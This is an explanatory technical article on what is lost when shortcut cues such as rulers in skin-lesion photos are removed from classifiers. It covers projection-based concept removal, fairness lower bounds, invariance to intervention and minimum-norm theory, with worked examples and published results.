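# What is lost when a shortcut is removed from a model: damage to valid signal and how to measure it

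## Shortcuts, corrections and the ways valid signal is lost

In machine learning, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but that the model should not rely on. Classifiers readily learn shortcuts because training favours any pattern that lowers the error, and a classifier that depends on one can fail where the pattern no longer holds. Researchers have developed many methods for removing shortcuts, but because a shortcut often occurs alongside real evidence, these methods may remove some of that evidence too.

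Skin cancer classifiers are the best-known case. Dermatologists commonly put a ruler under a mole before photographing it, according to *Graph clustering, variational image segmentation methods and Hough transform scale detection* (2016). *Machine learning modeling practices to support the principles of AI and ethics* describes a group of networks that had done well against board-certified dermatologists. In the images used for these networks, clinicians had included a ruler when they already thought the lesion more likely to be malignant, and the networks came to classify lesions with rulers as malignant. Surgical ink has the same effect. Doctors often mark a lesion for biopsy, so the ink shows which lesions were suspected, not which were cancerous (Omiye, Gui and colleagues, *Principles, applications, and future of artificial intelligence in dermatology*, 2023). In a clinic that photographs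 every lesion with a ruler, the association between rulers and malignancy would only produce false alarms.

But a ruler also shows how big the lesion is, and size matters to the diagnosis. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, change over time and a large diameter, especially one above 6 mm. *GraphDerm* (Yousefzadeh, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can infer physical scale from raw pixels alone. In a small Northwestern University study covered by Dermatology Times, dermatology staff and trainees judged the diameter to within 1 mm in 71% of cases with a ruler in the frame, but in 52% with neither a ruler nor an anatomical landmark. A model that responds to rulers may therefore be copying a doctor's suspicion, measuring the lesion, or both.

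The second case is a bird in front of a marsh. If most of the ducks in a training set swim and most of the sparrows perch in trees, a classifier can score well by detecting water, but it will misclassify a duck on a lawn. *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence* cites a similar model as a classic example: it told wolves from dogs by the snow under the wolves. Yet a marsh is evidence about which species live there, and a birdwatcher with a poor view of the animal should use it.

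An *artifact* is a shortcut that comes from how people made the data, such as the ruler, ink marks or sticking plasters. A natural marsh is a shortcut but not an artifact. *Core features* are the features the task is about, such as the lesion's own structure or the bird's body. *Legitimate signal* is information about the label that will still hold where the model is used, whichever feature carries it. A shortcut can therefore carry legitimate signal, as the ruler does when it gives the lesion's size.

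### From an image to a prediction

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the output of the previous one, and later layers tend to respond to more abstract properties, such as textures or whole objects. The numbers at a given layer are the network's *activations* for that image. We can split the network at any layer into two parts. The first turns the image into activations, and the second, the head, turns those activations into a score for each possible label.

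Sometimes a single unit in the list corresponds to something a person can name. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), researchers searched a melanoma network for such units and found that neuron 403 encoded the measurement scale bar. They classed it as spurious, along with a neuron for blue plasters. They also searched for valid concepts, including "large lesion", which a network would probably struggle to judge reliably from photographs of varying magnification without a scale.

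More often researchers look for a *concept direction*, also called a concept activation vector or CAV. They record the network's activations for images with the ruler and images without it, then compute a direction that points from the activations without the ruler towards those with it. One way is to train a linear classifier to separate the two sets and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. The further an image's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly the network is supposed to have detected a ruler.

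### Ways of correcting a model

A *correction* is any change to data, training, weights or activations meant to stop a model relying on a shortcut. The most direct kind changes the data. Engineers can crop out the ruler, mask the background or delete certain words from a text. They can also rebalance the set without editing any example, by collecting more ducks on land or weighting the few they have more heavily. To compute such weights, Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, shuffle the labels in a copy of the data, which breaks any link between bird and background, and train a second classifier to tell shuffled pairings from real ones. If the classifier gives a pairing a probability *p* of coming from the shuffled copy, the example gets the weight *p*/(1 − *p*). A duck on grass with *p* = 0.8 counts four times, and a duck on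 a lake with *p* = 0.2 counts a quarter.

Another approach penalises the network during training for relying on the shortcut. A network learns by reducing a loss, a number that measures its errors, and engineers can add a term to the loss that grows when the prediction depends on the shortcut. ProtoPDebug, one of the methods Enouen and Galhotra tested, collects image patches that a user has marked as irrelevant and penalises the network for responding to them.

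Both approaches need the training data and a fresh round of training, which for a large model may cost too much. Hence the appeal of correcting a finished model by *projection*, an operation that deletes the part of an activation lying along a chosen direction. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Reactive Model Correction*, work with a method called P-ClArC, which replaces an activation *a* by

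*h*(*a*) = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*),

where *v* is the artifact's concept direction, scaled to length one, and *z* is the average activation over images without the artifact. The product *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) measures how far the image lies from that average along *v*, and the formula subtracts exactly this much. Take a layer with only two units, a ruler direction of (1, 0) and an average of (1, 3). An image with activations (5, 2) becomes (1, 2). The first unit now sits at the average for ruler-free images and the second has not moved.

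In that example the second unit had nothing to do with rulers. More generally, the method assumes that all other concepts lie at right angles to the artifact's direction, which Bareeva and colleagues regard as rare in practice. Usually there is *entanglement*, meaning that two concepts' representations overlap, so changing one changes the other. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a horse detector that has learned to rely on the hurdles in show-jumping photographs. Hurdles have stripes, so deleting the hurdle direction also weakens the network's response to stripes, which it needs to tell horses from zebras. The deletion applies to every image, including *clean images*, which are test images without the artifact. Some methods in this family aim at *linear guardedness*, the property that no linear classifier can predict the removed concept better than a constant guess. This property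 does not guarantee that other concepts are preserved.

The last kind of correction applies to *concept bottlenecks*, which are models that predict through named concepts. One part of the model scores the image for "hooked beak", "beach", "forest" and so on, and a simple final layer computes the label from those scores. An expert can read the list of concepts and remove "beach". Enouen and Galhotra describe two ways this can go wrong. The remaining concepts may still contain some information about the removed one, or the model may have relied on the removed concept so heavily that it cannot predict well without it.

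Both problems appeared when six people removed concepts that looked spurious from models trained on Waterbirds, a benchmark in which researchers pasted birds onto land and water backgrounds. Enouen and Galhotra measured accuracy in the worst *subgroup*, where a subgroup is the part of the test set that shares a label and an artifact (here, the background). Removal raised this accuracy from 71.9% to 74.4% for a model with 100 to 200 concepts, but lowered it from 25.8% to 13.9% for a model with only 10 to 30, although the results varied enormously between sessions. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the smaller model had relied on the background instead of the bird. After ordinary retraining, the shortcut returned through other concepts, with "water" and "bamboo" rising into those the model used most.

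### Reading a fall in accuracy

After a correction, accuracy on the original test set often drops, but the drop is ambiguous because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and contains the same shortcut. A model can score well on it by detecting artifacts such as rulers. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* warns that such shortcuts usually fail to transfer to real-world data, so the benchmark score was already misleading before the correction. *Artifact-dependent accuracy* is the part of a model's score that came from the artifact and disappears when the artifact no longer tracks the label. Users lose nothing when it is removed, because they would not have had that accuracy in practice. *Collateral loss* is legitimate signal that a correction destroys, which makes the model less useful to them.

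A single accuracy figure cannot distinguish the loss of a shortcut from damage to valid signal. In an invented example, a test set holds 1,000 lesions, rulers appear mostly beside the malignant ones, and two different corrections each lower accuracy from 88% to 84%.

| Subgroup | Images | Original model | Correction A | Correction B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant, ruler | 400 | 95% | 84% | 93% |
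| Malignant, no ruler | 100 | 60% | 84% | 48% |
| Benign, ruler | 100 | 60% | 84% | 48% |
| Benign, no ruler | 400 | 95% | 84% | 93% |
| All images | 1,000 | 88% | 84% | 84% |

Correction A stopped the model relying on rulers. In a clinic where rulers were equally common beside both kinds of lesion, the original model would score 77.5% and the corrected one 84%. Correction B made the model worse in every subgroup, and the resulting model would score 70.5% in the same clinic.

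Measuring accuracy only on clean images would not isolate the loss of valid signal either. A model that takes a ruler as a sign of cancer also takes a missing ruler as a sign of health, so part of its success on benign lesions without a ruler depends on the shortcut too. In the table, correction A lowers accuracy on clean images from 88% to 84%, although it removes only the shortcut. Even correction A may hide some collateral loss, since a model that ignored the doctor's suspicion but still used the ruler to judge the lesion's size might have reached 87%.

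Accuracy shifts between groups in a similar way on real data. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, Khani and Liang (2020) trained a small network to predict from photographs of celebrities whether a person wears lipstick. One version also received a yes-or-no entry for earrings, which often go with lipstick in this collection. According to the Stanford AI Lab blog, the version with the entry reached 82% accuracy, and dropping the entry lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Accuracy fell for people who wore both or neither, and rose for people who wore only one of the two. When the entry was falsified at test time, the version that used it lost about 17 points. The value of keeping the entry therefore depends on whether earrings and lipstick still go together among the people the model will be used on.

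### Three sources of real loss

Khani and Liang distinguish three explanations, two of them from earlier work, for cases where a correction destroys useful signal. The simplest is that the cue carried information the core features lack. The Stanford AI Lab blog gives the example of a photograph so blurred that the object is hard to make out, while the background still suggests what it is. Even the best possible classifier would use the background there. The ruler is also such a cue, insofar as it gives the scale. GraphDerm is designed to use the ruler this way. It estimates the number of pixels per millimetre from the spacing of the ticks, then computes the lesion's area and perimeter. On a measure where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.981, against 0.944 for a model that used the image alone. GraphDerm also used the patient's age and sex and the site of the lesion, so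 the improvement can't be attributed to the scale alone.

A correction can also damage other features while removing the cue. The blog gives the example of a model that names the sport in a photograph. To stop the model from guessing from the athlete's gender, a correction removes the visual signs of gender, but in a picture of a weightlifter it also removes the weights and the bar. The barbell was a core feature and a valid reason to answer "weightlifting", so removing it was a mistake. The loss of the zebra's stripes is similar, but it happens in the activations instead of the picture.

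The third explanation applies even when the core features are sufficient and the correction leaves them intact. A large network has more parameters than its training examples can determine, so many settings fit the data equally well, and training tends to settle on one that is simple in a particular mathematical sense. Removing a cue changes which setting is simplest. Suppose the lipstick model's training photographs contain almost no evening dress. A model with the earrings entry gives weight to earrings, and because people often wear earrings with evening dress, it ends up treating evening dress as a sign of lipstick. Without the entry, nothing in training leads the model to give evening dress any weight. Removing the entry therefore makes the model worse on party photographs if evening dress really is a sign of lipstick, and better if it isn't. The celebrity experiment fits this account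 but cannot establish it, because the entry may have supplied information that the network could not extract from the pixels. Firmer support comes from a theorem by Khani and Liang for a simplified model in which the core features determine the label exactly.

The remedy depends on which explanation applies. If the core features lacked information, sharper photographs or a separate measurement of the lesion can supply it. If the removal damaged the barbell, a more precise method of removal is needed. If the problem is how the model generalises from limited data, the remedy is more varied training examples. Khani and Liang found that unlabelled examples can also help. A model trained with them, but without the cue, came close to the average accuracy of the model that had the cue, and falsifying the cue no longer affected its predictions.

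## Proofs that removal can cost accuracy

Many corrections try to make a model's output carry no information about the shortcut. One common technique trains a second network, the adversary, to guess the shortcut from the first network's activations, and penalises the first network whenever the guess succeeds. If this works completely, the prediction is *statistically independent* of the shortcut, so knowing that an image contains a ruler, for example, doesn't help anyone guess what the model will predict. When the shortcut is correlated with the label, this independence limits how accurate the model can be.

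### The price of independence

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower bound on this loss of accuracy. Their paper is about fairness, where the attribute is a person's sex or race, but the theorem holds for any attribute with two values. If a yes-or-no classifier answers yes equally often in both groups, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their label rates. A group's label rate is the share of its members whose true label is yes.

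In a hypothetical clinic, 30% of the lesions with a ruler are malignant, compared with 10% of those without. A classifier whose predictions are independent of the ruler must call the same share, *q*, of each group malignant. It therefore gets at least |0.30 − *q*| of the images with a ruler wrong, and at least |0.10 − *q*| of those without. The two error rates add up to at least 0.20 for any *q*, so at least one of them is 0.10 or more.

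The choice of *q* determines which group of images the errors fall in. At *q* = 0.10, the classifier can be perfect on images without a ruler, but it misses at least 20 of every 30 cancers in images with one. At *q* = 0.30, it can catch every cancer, but it raises a false alarm on at least 20 of every 100 images without a ruler. Overall accuracy may hide these errors. If one image in ten contains a ruler, missing two thirds of the cancers in that group lowers overall accuracy by only two percentage points.

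The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's design, so the bound still holds for a bigger network or a larger dataset. Partial correction lowers the bound. If the classifier predicts yes 5 percentage points more often for one group than for the other, the bound in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.15.

Zhao and Gordon tried the adversarial technique on data from the 1994 US census. The task was to predict whether an adult earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. The last column below shows their bound for each network, which is the 0.197 difference in label rates minus the gap between men and women in the network's rate of yes-answers.

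| Strength of adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' errors | Gap in yes-answers | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Errors rose as the adversary grew stronger, as the theory suggests, but the bound does not explain how much they rose. Even without an adversary, the errors summed to 0.275, more than the 0.197 that full independence requires. The last increase in adversary strength, from 5 to 50, added 0.065 to the sum but barely increased independence.

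Whether the drop in accuracy counts as collateral loss depends on where the model will be used. If rulers are equally common beside both kinds of lesion there, the label rates are equal and the bound is zero. Any accuracy lost on the original test set may then have depended on the artifact. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) prove a general result about this dependence in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. They call a correction effective if it removes information about the attribute that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless if what remains is as informative about the label as the whole input. With unlimited data, an ordinary model encodes the attribute only if it helps to predict the label beyond what the core features provide. A correction can therefore be effective only if the attribute helps in the training data, and harmless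 only if the attribute doesn't help in the test data. If both sets come from the same distribution, no correction can be both effective and harmless.

Jones and colleagues tested this on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and eye photographs, covering eleven pairings of dataset and patient attribute. On test images split at random from the same source, an adversarial correction left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, in both groups and in every pairing. The losses were largest where the attribute was hard to detect in the image. Jones and colleagues suggest that the features for the attribute and the disease may be more entangled in those cases. When they deliberately biased the training data and tested on unbiased images, the correction helped only if the attribute was easy to detect and the bias had altered how one group's images looked.

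More recent work treats the loss as a matter of degree. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives limits on how much other information a representation can keep once a concept is completely erased. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) gives the inequality γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/*L*, where γ is the damage to neighbouring concepts, κ measures how entangled the concepts are, ε is zero for perfect erasure and *L* is a constant. Raising ε from 0 to 0.5 halves the lower bound on damage, but if κ is above zero, perfect erasure always causes some damage.

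### Independence and invariance to intervention

A model's predictions can correlate with rulers even if rulers have no influence on them. In the clinic above, a perfect classifier that uses only the lesion would label 30% of the ruler images malignant and 10% of the others, because those are the true rates. Pasting a ruler into a photograph would not change its prediction. Requiring predictions to be independent of rulers would rule out this classifier, although it does exactly what its users want.

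It satisfies invariance to intervention, which *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines formally. Let *X*(*z*) be the image as it would have been if the cue had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is invariant if *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)) for every pair of values *z* and *z*′.

Researchers seldom have both versions of an example, so they often train for a statistical pattern that an invariant model would show. Veitch and colleagues proved that the right pattern depends on how the data arose. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes its visible signs, an invariant model's predictions are independent of the cue within each label, for example among malignant lesions and, separately, among benign ones. If the features cause the label, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful,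 and a common cause links the cue to the label, the predictions are independent of the cue overall. Training for the wrong pattern may fail to produce invariance or discard more information than necessary.

In an experiment on Amazon reviews, the words "the" and "a" carried an artificial mark that correlated with the star rating. Penalizing dependence on the mark within each rating cut the share of predictions that flipped when the mark changed to 1.4%, with little effect on accuracy. Penalizing overall dependence on the mark cut it only to 2.8% at best, and strong versions of that penalty reduced accuracy.

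Neither pattern quite fits rulers. The proof assumes that the parts of the image the cue does not affect are linked to it only through the label. Doctors break this assumption when they choose to place rulers beside the worse-looking lesions, even among malignant ones. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure discards too much in this case.

Making a model invariant to interventions on a cue can discard valid signal, because the model has to ignore everything the cue influences. Veitch and colleagues give the example of an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. A model invariant to enthusiasm cannot use the extra detail. Similarly, a model whose answer never changes when a ruler appears cannot use the ruler to measure the lesion.

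*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) tests models that predict which of two optimisation algorithms will do better on a mathematical function, using numerical summaries of the function. Both algorithms respond only to the order of the function's values, so stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order changes many of the summaries but never the outcome. The predictions should not change either. A model with all the summaries explained 85% of the variance on ordinary test functions and 23% on stretched ones. A model with only the summaries that stretching doesn't change explained 45% on both. A third model, with summaries computed from the ranks of the values, explained 66% on both. Discarding the affected summaries therefore lost at least 21 percentage points of valid signal that the rank-based summaries kept.

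### Differences in severity

In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023), Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues ask whether a medical network's activations should be free of information about a patient's age, sex or race. If the activations have the same distribution in every group, so do the predictions, and Zhao and Gordon's bound applies. A breast cancer classifier, for example, would then have to give positive results to men and women equally often.

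One fix is to require activations to match only within each class, so that sick women's resemble sick men's and healthy women's resemble healthy men's. This requirement can be met even if the disease is more common in one group. But a single class usually covers several stages or types of disease. If the sick patients in one group tend to be more severely ill, the activations can match only if the network gives some severe cases in that group the same activations as milder cases in the other. Those patients then receive the same risk score.

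Suppose, as an invented example, that 80% of the malignant lesions with a ruler are advanced, compared with 20% of those without. If a network must record "advanced" equally often in both groups, its error rates for stage in the two groups add up to at least 60 percentage points, the difference between 80% and 20%. This is true even if the network correctly labels every one of these lesions malignant.

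Petersen and colleagues add that matching can force a network to treat similar patients differently. To hide a real difference between groups, the network has to shift one group's activations relative to the other's, which requires detecting the group. It could learn, for example, to lower a lesion's risk score when there is a ruler beside it. The match also holds only on the dataset where the engineers enforced it. In a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, such a network would underestimate the risk for every patient.

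Petersen and colleagues discuss patient demographics, but these steps use only probability, so they apply equally to rulers, plasters or backgrounds. They note that their analysis extends to non-medical uses. Two of their points fit rulers particularly well. The first is the point about severity, since doctors choose where to put rulers. The second is that activations can reveal a group merely because they record signs of disease that are more common in it. Detecting a ruler from a network's activations therefore does not prove that the network uses the ruler, and a method that aims at linear guardedness may delete features of the lesion to prevent the detection.

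Their objections to invariance to intervention apply less well to rulers and ink marks. Nobody can say exactly how a chest X-ray would look if the same patient had been of the other sex. Torso shape, organ size and the appearance of the disease might all change, and someone must decide which of these to hold fixed. Adding a ruler requires few such decisions, because an editor can paste one beside the lesion without changing the lesion's pixels. Ink is harder to edit, since removing it means guessing what the skin underneath looks like.

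### Exact removal of a redundant cue

The theorem of Khani and Liang covers the remaining case, in which the cue adds nothing and its removal damages nothing else.

In Khani and Liang's setting, each example has a list of core features, *z*. The label, *y* = θ·*z*, and the cue, *s* = β·*z*, are both exact weighted sums of these features. Because *s* can be computed from *z*, deleting the cue removes no information. The training set has fewer examples than there are features, so many sets of weights fit it perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training produces the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, because gradient descent tends towards it in linear regression. They compare a full model, which uses the core features and the cue, with a core model, which uses only the core features.

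Their example has three features, with θ = (2, 2, 2) and β = (1, 2, −2). There is one training example, *z* = (1, 0, 0), which gives *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. The core model needs a weight of 2 on the first feature. It gives the other two features zero, since any other weight would add to the sum without improving the fit. Its squared weights sum to 4. The full model can put a weight of 1 on the first feature and 1 on the cue, for a sum of only 2. But the cue also contains the second and third features. Writing it out gives the full model's prediction as

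*z*₁ + *s* = *z*₁ + (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃) = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − 2*z*₃.

By using the cue, the full model in effect assigns weights to two features that never varied in training. The weight for the second feature is exactly right. The weight for the third has the wrong sign, which is worse than the core model's weight of zero.

| Test example | True label | Full model | Core model |
|---|---|---|---|
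| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Removing the cue therefore raises the error for groups that vary mostly in the second feature and lowers it for groups that vary mostly in the third. (The prose in Khani and Liang's paper and on the Stanford AI Lab blog has this reversed, but the weights given there lead to the result above.) If the two features vary independently around zero, removal raises the average squared error when the second has more than three times the variance of the third.

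The general condition follows the same logic. Both models are exact in the directions that the training examples cover, so only the uncovered part of a test example matters. For that part, the core model predicts zero, and the full model predicts *w* times the cue's value, where *w* is the weight that training gave to the cue. Removing the cue raises the error when the full model's prediction is, on average, closer to the truth than zero is. This requires that the cue and the label be related in the uncovered directions as they are in training, and that *w* be less than twice its ideal value.

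### Why balanced data guarantees nothing

Khani and Liang proved that removing the cue may not help even after the data is rebalanced. The model may also still use the cue after rebalancing, because the cue's weight depends on the core features as well as on the counts.

Suppose an invented training set has four images, one for each combination of ruler (+1 if present, −1 if absent) and label (+1 if malignant, −1 if benign). Each image's core-feature vector is at right angles to the others. The vector has length 1 in the two images where the ruler and label values agree, and length 2 in the other two. Fitting the images with shorter vectors from core features alone takes large weights. The minimum-norm solution reduces those weights by giving the ruler a weight of 3/7, although rulers and malignancy are unrelated in the data. Whether the ruler's weight helps or harms accuracy on new images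 again depends on the directions that the four training images do not cover.

Khani and Liang proved that removing a cue can lower the error on one test set and raise it on another, even when both test sets and the training set share the same list of cues and labels. For almost any such list, balanced or not, they construct core features for the three sets that produce this result. The exception is when the label is an exact multiple of the cue, in which case removal never helps. They proved a similar result for cues and labels that depend on entirely different core features.

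Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on another. If two cues both fit the training data, the minimum-norm solution spreads the weight between them. In one example, each cue has a weight of 2/3, and removing the second raises the first's weight to 1. Similarly, a skin model that can no longer use the ruler may depend more on ink.

### Lipstick, earrings and self-training

In the celebrity experiment, Khani and Liang tested these ideas on a nonlinear network. They trained on 1,000 labelled photographs and repeated the experiment 50 times. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. For "Falsified" accuracy, an answer counts as right only if it stays right whichever value the earrings entry takes.

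| Subgroup | Share of photographs | With entry | With entry, falsified | Without entry | Without entry, self-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 58.7 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 76.4 | 84.1 | 85.2 |
| All | 100 | 83.5 | 66.7 | 82.5 | 83.2 |

The overall loss was small, but accuracy fell by almost 11 points for people who wore both and rose by nearly 26 for people who wore only earrings. If the four subgroups were equally large, removal would raise accuracy from 73.3% to 77.6%. Removal deleted only the separate entry for earrings, which stayed visible in the photographs. The experiment therefore matches the theory's exact removal of a redundant input, but it does not show what would happen if someone painted the earrings out.

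They also found some evidence that a shortage of data causes the loss. In a second experiment, they placed two handwritten digits side by side, and the digits matched 90% of the time. The task was to name the left-hand digit, and the cue was an entry that named the right-hand digit. With 1,000 labelled images, removing the entry lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on mismatched pairs. These differences shrank as the training set grew and covered more directions.

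They propose *robust self-training* as a remedy. The full model first labels a large set of unlabelled examples (50,000 for the photographs). A new model without the cue then trains on both the true labels and these artificial ones. In the linear setting, with enough unlabelled examples to cover every direction, the new model makes exactly the same predictions as the full model without needing the cue. In the three-feature example, it would learn the weights (2, 2, −2), so it would reproduce both the full model's mistake and the prediction it got right by chance.

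The copy was less exact on the photographs, which helped because people who wore only earrings kept nearly all of their gain. The linear theory does not predict this, so it may not happen elsewhere.

Self-training helped less on Wikipedia comments, where the task was to detect toxic language and the cues were 17 identity words, such as "gay" and "black". Masking the words lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%, and self-training brought it back to 89.6%. Accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic comments containing "gay" and rose by 19 on harmless ones. Khani and Liang found that some comments are toxic when they refer to one identity but not another, so the masked word was real evidence. Unlabelled text cannot restore that evidence once the word is gone. They also found that annotators had marked some comments as toxic merely for calling someone gay, and accuracy that came from matching those labels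 should not be restored.

### What the proofs assume

Zhao and Gordon's bound applies to yes-or-no predictions that are independent or nearly independent of the cue, and the label rates have to come from where the model will be used. It does not restrict a correction that seeks only invariance to intervention. As the census example showed, it may not constrain an imperfect network at all. Jones and colleagues' theorem covers more kinds of bias, but it assumes unlimited training data and does not quantify the loss.

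Khani and Liang assume a linear model, noiseless labels and fewer examples than features. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, allow noisy labels and more examples than features, and add a penalty on large weights. They prove that, under some conditions on the data, the model relies on the cue at the penalty strength that gives the lowest test error, even though the cue adds no information about the label beyond the core features. This holds only while the cue stays correlated with the core features. If the two vary independently at test time, the more the model relies on the cue, the higher its minimum error.

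There is less theory for networks that learn their own features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses how a nonlinear network comes to rely on a shortcut under ordinary training, but not the effect of removing that shortcut.

Even in the linear case, the training data alone are not enough to check the condition for harm, because it depends on how the cue and the label relate in directions those data do not cover. Labelled examples from where the model is deployed could be enough, but if they are available, it is simpler to use them to measure each subgroup's accuracy before and after the correction.

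Khani and Liang's theorem also compares two separately trained models, whereas projection edits one that is already trained. In their three-feature example, setting the cue to zero in the full model without retraining leaves the weights (1, 0, 0). The edited model then predicts 1 for its training example, whose label is 2, so it loses accuracy in the one direction where both trained models were perfect.

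## Why deleting a concept direction damages other concepts

How much valid signal a projection removes depends on the direction it deletes. Researchers usually have to estimate that direction from data in which the artifact and the label occur together, so the estimated direction also partly represents the label.

### How the direction tilts toward the label

The simplest estimate of the ruler direction is the *mean difference*, the average activation on images with a ruler minus the average on images without one. If malignant lesions are more common in the images with rulers, this difference reflects malignancy as well as rulers.

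An invented layer with two units shows the size of the effect. One unit holds a core feature, *m*, which is +1 for a malignant lesion and −1 for a benign one, and the other holds the artifact, *a*, which is +1 if there is a ruler and −1 if there isn't. Half the lesions are malignant, half the images contain a ruler, and *m* and *a* agree in 90% of images. Among images with a ruler, *m* averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and among the others it averages −0.8. The difference between the two groups' means is therefore (1.6, 2), which points along (0.8, 1). A ruler changes only the second unit, so the true artifact direction is (0, 1). The mean difference is off by about 39 degrees, but it would point in exactly the right direction if *m* and *a* agreed in 50% of images.

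Suppose an engineer now deletes the direction (0.8, 1) by orthogonal projection, as P-ClArC would apart from a constant shift. For a malignant lesion with a ruler, at (1, 1), the projection subtracts 1.8/1.64, or about 1.10, times (0.8, 1). This leaves (0.12, −0.10), so *m* drops from 1 to 0.12. A malignant lesion without a ruler moves from (1, −1) to (1.10, −0.88), so *m* rises slightly. Deleting the true direction would have left *m* at 1 in both images.

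The damage occurs in the 90% of images where the lesion and the ruler agree. The sign of *m* is still correct there, but its magnitude is one eighth of what it was. If a later layer read *m* with random noise of standard deviation 0.5, it would get the sign wrong in 40% of these images, compared with 2% before the deletion.

The projection also has not removed the ruler's influence. What remains of each image is a multiple of *m* − 0.8*a*, so adding a ruler beside a malignant lesion, which used to raise the evidence for malignancy, now lowers it.

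### Why an accurate probe can still tilt

Linear classifiers trained to find a concept direction are called *probes*. In the example, a probe can identify every ruler from *a* alone, without using *m*. One common kind, the maximum-margin probe, places its boundary so that the gap to the nearest training examples (the margin) is as wide as possible. Here it would find the direction (0, 1) exactly.

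That success depends on details of the data. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) study a case that should favour the probe, in which the core features and the concept's features occupy separate units and the concept's features suffice for perfect accuracy. Their lemma concerns the training examples closest to the boundary of the best probe that uses only the concept's features. If the core features also separate those examples by concept, the maximum-margin probe will give the core features some weight.

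The proof starts from the clean probe and adds a little weight on the core features. This moves the examples closest to the boundary further from it. Other examples may move nearer, but they started far enough away that the margin still widens. The probe therefore tilts toward the core features even though this doesn't make it more accurate, and the core features need to correlate with the concept only among the examples closest to the boundary.

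A small change to the example can cause this. Suppose the artifact unit is still ±1 where the lesion and the ruler agree, but ±2 where they disagree, perhaps because the ruler is easier to see in those photographs. The directions (0, 1) and (1, 2) both classify every image correctly, but (1, 2) has a margin of 3/√5, or about 1.34, compared with 1 for (0, 1), so training selects it. Deleting (1, 2) cuts *m* from 1 to 0.4 for a malignant lesion with a ruler.

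Under mild conditions, the lemma also covers logistic regression probes, because logistic regression on separable data converges to the maximum-margin solution with enough training.

### Repeated deletion

Deleting one direction often leaves the concept detectable, so iterative nullspace projection repeats the deletion. Engineers train a probe, delete its direction, train another probe on what is left, and continue until no linear probe beats a constant guess.

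Kumar and colleagues prove that when the probe is tilted, the first deletion mixes the core features with the concept's features, and later deletions cannot separate them. Removing more of the concept therefore also removes more of the core features. If a probe relies entirely on core features, the deletion damages those features and leaves the concept untouched. Deleting each new probe direction also shrinks the activations, and enough rounds can reduce them to zero.

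In the modified example, two rounds of deletion erase everything. Deleting (1, 2) puts every image on a single line. On that line, 90% of the ruler images fall on one side of zero and 90% of the others fall on the opposite side, because the position still reflects the lesion. A second probe can therefore detect rulers with 90% accuracy. Deleting that probe's direction moves every image to zero.

To test the theory on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues began with text classifiers that they had reason to think did not use the concept, because each was trained only on examples with a single value of it. The concept therefore could not help predict the label, and a sound removal method should have no effect on such a classifier. They then fitted the projections on datasets in which label and concept agreed to varying degrees, keeping the classifier's final layer fixed.

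In a synthetic task, the classifier had to say whether a sentence contained a number word, and the concept was the sentence's length. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the level of guessing, however often the label and concept agreed, and it fell sooner when they agreed more often. In a task from the MultiNLI dataset, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Accuracy again fell to the level of guessing, except when label and concept were unrelated. On two sets of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60% when label and concept were correlated.

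Stopping early did not avoid the problem. In the synthetic task with 80% agreement, accuracy began to drop at the 27th iteration. By then, the projection had made a clean classifier depend on the shortcut, and changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the correction.

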